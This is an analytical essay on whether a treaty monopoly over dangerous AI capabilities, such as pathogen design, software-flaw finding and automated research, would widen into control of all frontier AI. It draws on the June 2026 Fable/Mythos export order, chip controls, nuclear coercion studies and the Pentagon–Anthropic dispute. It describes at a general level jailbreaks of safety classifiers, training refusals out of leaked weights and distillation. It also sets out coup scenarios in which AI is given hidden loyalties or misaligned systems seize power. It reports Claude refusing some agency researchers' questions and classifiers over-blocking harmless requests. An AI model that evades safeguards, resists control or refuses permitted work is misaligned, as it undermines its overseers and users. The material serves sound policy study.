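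Filtering had a smaller effect in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. It lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering works better as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models, which were still tiny by commercial standards, would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to regain the lost medical ability.

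In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method that would suit a monopoly better. They trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in particular weights, which they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a model forget. One training run could therefore produce a complete model for the holder and a reduced one for everybody else, and the treaty could define the controlled item as the deleted weights.

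If these results hold for the largest models, pathogen design could have a reasonably clear boundary, because it depends on specialised knowledge that most users never need. Restricting that knowledge would hinder biologists, whose legitimate work uses some of it. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already lists removing a dangerous capability among its possible responses to unacceptable risk.

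None of these experiments removed the ability to find software flaws, and the same approach would probably work less well for that ability. A developer could filter out hacking manuals and published exploits, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them may still work out the attacks. To prevent that, the developer would have to filter out so much code that the model would no longer be useful for programming.

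The Vulnerability Office's treaty would therefore probably have to define a dangerous capability by the kind of access people have to a model. OpenAI and its rivals could keep selling general models that refuse dangerous requests, but only the Office could run a version without the refusals. This definition works as long as companies keep their weights secret. Once a model that capable is available to download, anyone can train the refusals out of it, and the Office would have to suppress the whole model to keep its exclusive right.

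## Whether control of dangerous capabilities spreads to all frontier AI

The third premise of the case for a narrow monopoly is that the Vulnerability Office would not need much wider powers to keep its access exclusive. The Office could need such powers even if a treaty limited its exclusive right to one kind of access.

The argument against this premise is that the Office would end up governing all of frontier AI, even if nobody acted in bad faith. The general models that companies sell have much the same skill as the Office's model, so the Office would have to control the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can train those safeguards out, so it would have to control who holds weights. Other developers will soon build models that are just as good, so it would have to control training. Training needs chips and gets cheaper with research, so it would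 have to control chips and research too.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett gives the fullest account of these dependencies and concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do mass harm, if it can help build a model that does, or if somebody could modify it into either. The modification criterion is as broad as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's clause on subtle alterations.

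### Two versions of one model

In June 2026 Anthropic separated a dangerous capability from most of a model's other uses. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software. If the Office had an exclusive right to Mythos, accountants and translators could still use Fable.

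This arrangement still has drawbacks for people outside the monopoly. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so programmers lost some help with ordinary tasks. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controlling use in this way requires companies to monitor their users and judge their intentions.

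A harder objection is that users can sometimes trick the safeguards with unusual prompts, called *jailbreaks*. Anthropic thinks making any model immune to them is probably impossible. But many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, which may be no more dangerous than what other tools already offer. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. With a scale like this, the Office could order a company to repair its filter without taking over the model. A *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much more serious. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable, though it expects someone eventually will.

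Anyone who wants to train the safeguards out of a model needs its weights, so the Office would want power to inspect how companies store them. This would extend its mandate, but it need not affect what the companies sell. As with Euratom-style accounting, the difficulty is proving that no other copy exists. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

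### The order of 12 June

The US government overrode Anthropic's two-version arrangement three days after it began. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe how this happened in *The week that changed AI*. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards while testing it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

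The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

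A report of one way to bypass one filter had thus led to the removal of two models for all users and all purposes. Mythos users were already allowed to hunt for flaws and didn't need a jailbreak, so the Amazon finding doesn't explain why the order covered that model.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, writing to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos without a licence. The order still applied to Fable, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer Fable. This makes sense if the government's real concern was who the users were, because a list of partners is much easier to check than the public.

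The restrictions had already begun to reach other companies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), another developer announced on the same day that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

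The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much vaguer aim than repairing a filter.

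### Rival explanations

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor. When the company later tested weaker models on the same material, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration attack in the report. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Anthropic had a product to defend, but its account provides the most detailed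 public evidence about the jailbreak, and Sacks's account provides no comparable evidence.

Other reports suggest that the jailbreak was not the main reason. According to Fortune (2026), the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware instead describes Semafor as reporting a suspicion that the group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA wanted emergency controls even before Fable came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China.

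The order may also have had little to do with security. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and labelled it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. If dislike of Anthropic played a part, the control spread for political reasons, and a better technical definition would not have stopped it.

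Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, distinguishes two standards the government could have applied. The first, which was in effect Anthropic's test, restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. The second restricts any model that has a sensitive capability, however common the capability is, and would cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second standard, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. An agency short of experts would also tend to drift towards this standard, because it is easier to administer when officials need not track what every rival model can do.

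### Weights, answers or access

Rozenshtein describes three possible answers to the legal question of what, if anything, Anthropic had exported. A control on the weights would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees but no ordinary user, since the weights never leave the company's servers. A control on dangerous outputs would cover responses that help with an attack. Lutnick chose the third option, a control on access, which covers every prompt from every foreigner, including a request for a recipe.

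His letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Although this second provision concerns a few hostile countries, he used it to exclude Canadians and Japanese as well. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly routine for chip equipment, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

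The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. The government's best counterargument is that users can copy a model through *distillation*, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

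Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later. Mayer Brown considers a narrow reading possible, in which the department wanted to stop attacks, not to control AI in general. Even on that reading, the department used the broadest of the three controls, because a control on weights would not have reached users and a control on outputs depended on filters it did not trust.

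### From attack tools to "world-leading" models

China's Ministry of Commerce announced a draft export ban in the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson report that it would prohibit exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face restrictions on use abroad. Because this added restriction depends on a model's rank rather than on what it can attack, it could apply to a model that leads the world in translation but is no use for hacking.

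An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees AI hacking skills as strategic assets, which would help explain the broader wording. Preventing attacks doesn't require controlling harmless models, but a government that also wants to keep a national advantage has a reason to control every good model.

Chinese companies have responded both narrowly and broadly. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of new models before releasing them, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. A founder of a Chinese AI safety company called removing attack material from training cheap and effective but "not perfect". If it works well enough, developers can comply with a ban on attack tools and keep publishing their models. Adjusting a model to comply with a ban on world-leading models would require making it worse overall.

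### Chips, and then the customers' customers

The United States has expanded its chip controls by closing one loophole after another. After it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, those companies began renting the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of the chips. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.) A new rule to close this loophole took effect on 19 November 2026.

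A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

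The rule extends beyond the original sale. If a data centre later starts serving such companies, its owner needs permission for chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre won't share information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known of a forbidden use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil generally need a licence unless the customer is an American company that meets the reporting rules.

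WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also backed a bill to give itself the power to control it. The bureau now claims authority over a service, much as Lutnick had done with Fable, because its controls on the chips themselves had gaps.

The rule also applies regardless of what the chips are used for, except for an exemption for systems that recommend products and videos. It covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips to train a medical chatbot in the same way as one training a hacking model. But the same rule formally ended the Biden administration's unenforced controls on model weights, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). American officials stopped trying to control files and tightened controls on physical goods,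 which they can count.

### The arithmetic of diffusion

Restricting chips delays competitors by less each year, because the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24, in four years.

Other estimates are much higher. Barnett cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

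| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^18 |

An H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 750 of them, the limit in the November rule, would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. After four years of progress at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the same work would take only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which 750 chips could do in about seven weeks. A limit that is a serious obstacle today would then be a minor one. At the highest rate, a single chip could do the work in under six hours after four years. That is hard to believe, which is a reason not to extrapolate the highest estimate that far ahead.

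The same formula shows how long a leader can stay ahead. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level after log 10 / log *f* years, which is about two years and one month if *f* is 3, and about seven months if it is 60. The calculation assumes that followers learn the better methods, but companies may keep these secret. Followers can also catch up faster by distilling a leader's model, which the formula does not include.

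Open-weight models are slightly behind on some hacking tasks and probably much further behind on others. In Anthropic's June tests, Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, found the same flaws as Fable and wrote the same demonstration attack. But these tasks were routine, and Anthropic says no other model finds and exploits flaws as well as Mythos 5. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks by the time the ban ended. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a deliberate appeal to customers who no longer trusted American suppliers.

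An exclusive right to a dangerous capability would become worthless once other developers caught up, unless its holder could stop them. Stopping them would become intrusive, as Barnett shows. If developers learned to train one model across many small clusters, governments might have to monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. Enforcing a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty might mean interviewing researchers regularly about their work. This is conceivable because fairly few people can advance the frontier, but interviews would not help once AI systems could do the research themselves.

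The best reply is that a narrow monopoly need not last. If one developer held the only model able to find a certain class of software flaws, a year might be enough to repair the most important software, and the Office could then let other developers build the same capability. This works for flaws that engineers can fix, but not for pathogen design, because people remain vulnerable to a new virus however long the holder's head start was.

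### Secret from birth

Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent for an exclusive right over knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power *Restricted Data* unless the government decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. An idea could be restricted as soon as a private citizen thought of it, even if that person had never seen a classified document.

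In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a small American magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and the magazine planned to publish his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if Morland had pieced it together from public information. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication with an injunction. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

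The control had spread from government laboratories to a journalist's own deductions, because the law covered what people knew, however they had learned it. It collapsed once a second outsider worked out the same thing. A treaty that gave the Vulnerability Office every model above a certain level of hacking skill would resemble this "born secret" rule, since a company's model would become the Office's property during training, perhaps before the company knew what the model could do.

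But born secrecy did not spread to all of physics. In 1954 Congress changed the law to let private companies build nuclear power stations, and officials later declassified most of what a civilian industry needed. The rule could still cover private research on the most sensitive subjects, as in 2001, when the government classified parts of a laser enrichment process that an Australian company had developed. The rule's scope could shrink because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, which governments controlled. By contrast, anyone who obtains the weights of a hacking model needs little more than a few chips to use it.

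### Mandates that spread and mandates that need not

The mandates most likely to spread are those that promise a result the holder can't achieve alone. If a treaty guarantees that nobody outside the Office will ever have a certain level of hacking skill, every leaked copy, new competitor and improvement in training falls within the Office's mandate. If the computation needed to reach that level falls threefold each year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train at the start of the Office's ten-year term would take about 1.7 × 10^21 at the end. That is below the level at which monitoring would start even under MIRI's draft treaty, and one H100 could do that much in about seven weeks. The Office could then enforce its exclusive right only if it had authority over individual chips.

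A mandate is broad from the start if it covers models by their rank or covers all access to a model. A right to the "world-leading" models always includes the industry's most valuable products, and a right to control all access affects even people who will never ask about software flaws.

A mandate over a named version of a model, such as one that covers Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, can stay narrow. The Office would control one set of unfiltered systems, inspect security at the few companies whose weights could recreate them, and order repairs when a jailbreak let attackers do something new. It would have no claim on a competitor's independent model, and its exclusive right would end when comparable capabilities became freely available. A mandate can also stay fairly narrow if developers can remove the dangerous capability and keep the rest of the model, as data filtering may allow for parts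 of biology.

In June 2026, officials took export regulations that referred to particular countries and military uses and, within a day, applied them to every foreigner in the world. Narrow wording would not have been enough to stop them. To prevent such an expansion, the mandate would need an outside body that could suspend an order quickly, because Anthropic's models were available again before a lawsuit could have helped.

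## Whether sole control of a dangerous capability gives power over everything else

Even a mandate that never widens could make its holder very powerful, because the listed capability might be enough to control the people who are supposed to enforce the limits. That would contradict the fourth premise. Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as power over someone and on which capability the holder has.

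### Threats, and power that needs no threats

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Coercion* (1969), analysed coercion as a successful threat: one person says he will make another worse off if she does something, and she refrains to avoid that. To tell threats from offers, Nozick used a baseline, the normal or morally expected course of events. A threat would leave her worse off than this baseline, and an offer better off. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), made the baseline plainly moral. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

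Suppose the Vulnerability Office won't search a hospital's software until the hospital stops criticising the Office. This is a threat if the hospital has a right to the service, but only a withheld favour if the Office may choose its customers.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes a kind of power that works without threats. In Pettit's terms, someone *dominates* you if he can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces him to take your interests into account, even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating, but he is still dominated because his master could beat him at any time.

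A holder that never threatens anyone can therefore dominate people without coercing them. Imagine a finance minister deciding whether to cut the Office's budget. The Office has always behaved well, but she knows that it could read her private messages or stop her ministry's payments, and that nobody could prove it, so she leaves the budget alone. The Office dominates her even though it has not coerced her, since it made no threat. A rule against attacks would not help much if nobody could detect a breach.

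Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so the minister loses little if the Office would almost certainly leave her alone. That is reasonable while the Office has good managers, but she can't know who will run it in five years. Other critics object that any large enough group could gang up on anybody, which would make domination universal. But ganging up normally requires many people to agree, and a body with very capable AI might not need their agreement.

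Pettit objects only to uncontrolled power. A tax office can take people's money without dominating them if courts and voters control how it does so. A sole holder of a dangerous capability could be controlled in the same way. The most worrying capabilities are therefore those that a holder could use to defeat such controls.

### Three sole holders compared

Suppose three treaties each give a different body sole control of one capability: designing pathogens, finding software flaws, or automating AI research (using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers). Some years later, each body's director secretly decides to use that capability to gain power over the member states.

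The director with the pathogens has a terrible weapon but little influence. A contagious disease crosses borders, so releasing one would also threaten his own country. He could conceal a release, because investigators often struggle to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one, but a secret release would not win him concessions. Pathogens would not help him read other people's messages, and skill in designing them carries over mostly to other work in biology. A vaccine reserved for his own side would make the threat more usable, though it would be hard to vaccinate a whole population in secret.

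The director who controls the software flaws can target a single ministry, judge or bank account and choose how much harm to do, from delaying a payment to shutting down a hospital. The victim may never learn who was responsible. The access he needs for sabotage also lets him spy. Spying may be the most valuable use of that access, because he can find out which of his overseers plan to vote against him and what they would like to hide. He could also steal another company's model weights and acquire capabilities that his mandate does not list. The flaws do not give him control over paper ballots, soldiers or anything else that does not run on connected software.

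Automated research harms nobody directly, but its sole holder can use it to develop systems for hacking, weapons design or mass persuasion, and to an outsider this could look much like the research the mandate allows. The holder's lead would also tend to grow. Suppose everyone else's methods improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and the holder's research runs at twice the pace, so that its methods improve ninefold a year. After two years the holder needs a ninth of the computing power its rivals need for the same result, and after four years about an eightieth.

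| | Pathogen design | Software flaws | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder aim it at chosen targets? | Poorly, if the disease is contagious | Yes, even at one person | Only through what it builds |
| Can the holder deny using it? | Often | Often | Yes, if the work resembles permitted research |
| Is it useful for spying? | No | Yes | Only through what it builds |
| Does it lead to other capabilities? | Mostly within biology | Some, by theft | Nearly all that AI can have |

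The answers differ because political power depends less on how much harm a capability could do than on how precisely its holder can use it and what else the capability can produce. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for pathogen design, where the case for a risk of mass death is also strongest. It is doubtful for software flaws. It is almost certainly false for automated research, because a body with sole control of the research process also has a head start on everything that process can produce.

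### Nuclear weapons and failed threats

Nuclear weapons offer the best historical evidence on whether an extreme capability lets its owner coerce others. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which discourages an attack, from *compellence*, which forces someone to change course or give something up. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse the two. If the sole holder of a dangerous AI capability wanted to rule its overseers, it would need compellence.

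Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, gives fuller results from 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state made a demand and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

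| Comparison | Success with nuclear weapons | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons, against all other cases | 16% | 33% |
| All threats, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Non-nuclear targets only, other factors held constant | 24% | 40% |

The factors held constant include conventional strength, the history of conflict and what was at stake. Nuclear challengers seem to do worse than other challengers, but the difference in the statistical model was not significant. They succeeded in only ten of 49 cases, and a simple calculation that treats the cases as independent puts their true success rate between about 11 and 34 per cent. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a large nuclear advantage. The failures include American demands that North Korea release the USS *Pueblo* and that Iran free the embassy hostages,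 and Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falklands.

Success rates can mislead if stronger states ask for more. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. Both groups succeed half the time, but the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related problem, that nuclear states might make demands that are harder to win. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. This helps their case, but it doesn't show how much territory the states demanded.

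Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, object that states can often see a crisis coming and back down before anyone makes a threat. The crises that still occur are between well-matched opponents, so the weapons' influence is hard to detect. In an earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and argue that a large nuclear advantage should help most when the threat surprises the target.

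Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Sechser and Fuhrmann. In his theory, a nuclear crisis is a contest of risk-taking, and the state with the larger arsenal can take more risk because it would suffer less in a war. According to South Asian Voices, his data cover 20 crises from 1945 to 2001, with 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

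Twenty crises is a small sample, and pairings from the same crisis are not independent. Higgins et al. reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. Sechser and Fuhrmann also object to Kroenig's source, the International Crisis Behavior data set, because about 85 per cent of its crisis observations contain no coercive threat. For example, the data set counts the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither country threatened the other. On Duck of Minerva, Kroenig defends the data as well tested and widely accepted.

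The two studies also cover different situations. Kroenig asks whether the stronger of two nuclear powers tends to win, whereas the sole holder of a capability would face opponents that do not have it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figure of 16 per cent for one-sided nuclear threats is closer to that situation and offers some reassurance about monopolies on weapons that destroy cities.

### What carries over to AI

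Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats fail. A bomb can destroy a city but can't seize it. Using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. And the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so few people believe it would accept those consequences. These reasons apply fairly well to pathogens, which are also hard to use without causing a catastrophe.

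They apply poorly to software flaws. An intruder can take what he wants, whether money, a document or control of a power station. Delaying one ministry's payments takes little effort and may go unpunished, so a threat to do it is believable even in a minor dispute.

Cyberattacks have weaknesses as threats. An attacker who makes a demand gives up some deniability, because the demand suggests who is behind it. If he proves that he can break in, he also shows the victim what to repair. The sole holder of a flaw-finding model loses less by revealing a flaw, since it can search for another.

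More seriously, we can learn little about domination from the nuclear studies. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include only cases in which one state demanded something from another and threatened force. They would miss the finance minister who leaves the Office's budget alone without being threatened. Henry Kissinger thought the Soviet nuclear arsenal would similarly influence every calculation without any open threat, and a record of failed threats can't disprove that.

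### Fewer people to refuse

Rulers with nuclear weapons still need other people. To seize or hold a country, a ruler needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work.

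"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three routes to a coup. A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone could hide a loyalty in systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup needs. A monopoly deliberately creates that exclusive access. It also leaves everyone else without comparable AI to detect or resist a plot.

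Suppose a plotter needs the help of 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing him. The chance that nobody exposes him is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number of helpers he needs to ten, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real soldiers do not decide independently, because many will join whichever side they expect to win, so needing many helpers is less of an obstacle than this calculation suggests. Even so, replacing most of them with AI would make exposure much less likely.

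Whether a holder limited to one capability could do all this depends on the capability. The Vulnerability Office could not, as long as people still make up most armies and police forces. It could paralyse a government by hacking, but it would still need people to arrest ministers and patrol the streets. Its power would grow as armies came to rely on robots that it could break into, even if its mandate stayed the same. A plotter who controlled automated research could use it to develop whatever other capabilities they lacked.

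A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared, argues that a plotter who relies on AI to take power can't easily use people to keep the AI under control. Misaligned systems, ones with goals their makers did not intend, could therefore take power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still start a coup that nobody controls.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

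A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a private company and a government can each fear the other's control over AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed.

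On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This did more than end a contract, because it let the Pentagon stop other contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The law behind that designation requires a risk from an "adversary".

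On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It found that the Pentagon designated Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before such an exclusion, but the court called this a harmless error.

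The government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that officials feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Some of this evidence is weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

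On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the California judge's injunction blocks one designation and the other stays in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

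Whether the Pentagon coerced Anthropic depends on the baseline. If it had only declined to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, it would have made an offer and withdrawn it. The California ruling implies that it did something worse, since on Wertheimer's account a company has a right not to suffer for its speech. On the Washington court's view of the facts, the government bargained hard but lawfully. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand.

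The Pentagon also had reason to fear domination, because it did not want a supplier's terms to decide what it could do in a war. But it could buy from other suppliers, and Anthropic had other customers. If Anthropic had been the only legal source of a military capability, the Pentagon could not have bought it elsewhere and would have had a much stronger motive to take control of the company. Government ownership would end that conflict, but it would also remove a supplier that could refuse to help with domestic surveillance. The Vulnerability Office would answer to thirty governments, so no single government could easily dictate its terms, except perhaps the one hosting its data centre, which could send in police.

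## Necessity, proportionality and the search for milder means

The Vulnerability Office would restrict other people even if it never threatened anyone. Security firms would lose business, and hospitals could no longer search their own software with the best tools. The fifth premise is that no milder measure would be enough. Courts in many countries test claims like this with a method called *proportionality*, and European judges have applied parts of it to state monopolies over alcohol and betting.

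### Four steps

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, sets out the method in *Proportionality* (2012). A law that limits a right has to pass four steps:

1. It has a legitimate aim, such as preventing mass harm.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it does something to achieve that aim.
3. It is necessary, because no alternative would achieve the aim equally well and restrict the right less.
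4. The gain is worth the loss.

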